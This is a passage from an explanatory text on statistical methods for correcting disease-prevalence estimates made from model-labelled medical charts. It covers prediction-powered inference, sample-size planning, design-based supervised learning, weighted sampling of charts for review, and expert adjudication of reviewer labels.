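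Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and a newer version of the method chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate. The benefit then depends on how strongly the model's answers correlate with the reviewers'. With the Calgary accuracy figures and a very large number of patients, combining the model with 300 reviewed charts would be as informative as reviewing about 610 charts for diabetes, but only about 340 for hypertension. With λ fixed at 1, the hypertension model would make the estimate slightly less precise than the 300 charts alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of charts, and warns that researchers who treat model labels as true will choose samples that are too small.

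Replacing the model's answers with the reviewers' for the 300 patients, while keeping the model's for the rest, would lower the prevalence in the example only from 85.1% to 84.7%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines research based on model-labelled text, points out that this approach leaves the model's bias in place. It also describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, that handles regressions as well. This method remains valid however biased the model is, provided that every patient had some chance of review and the researchers know that chance.

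Simple random samples work poorly when the important errors are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from job advertisements, where 13% of the ads belonged to the group of interest and the model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 ads would contain about 18 missed cases, and the precision of the correction would depend on them. A team can review more charts from patients who are more likely to be missed cases, such as unflagged people taking a relevant drug, and weight the results to account for each patient's chance of selection. Reviewers should not know the outcome of the study when they label the charts, in case it influences them.

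Comparing groups requires reviewing more charts. If the 300 charts came equally from ten hospitals, a prevalence estimate based only on one hospital's 30 reviews would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

All these methods assume that the reviewers are correct. Goodman and colleagues found that reviewers are often wrong when they reread disputed notes about nursing home residents. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) proposes three layers of labels. The model labels every patient, ordinary reviewers label a sample, and experts decide the correct labels for part of that sample. The experts' decisions are used to correct the reviewers' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the model's. For example, a hospital could have nurses read 500 charts and ask two specialists to settle the diagnoses in a random 100 of them.
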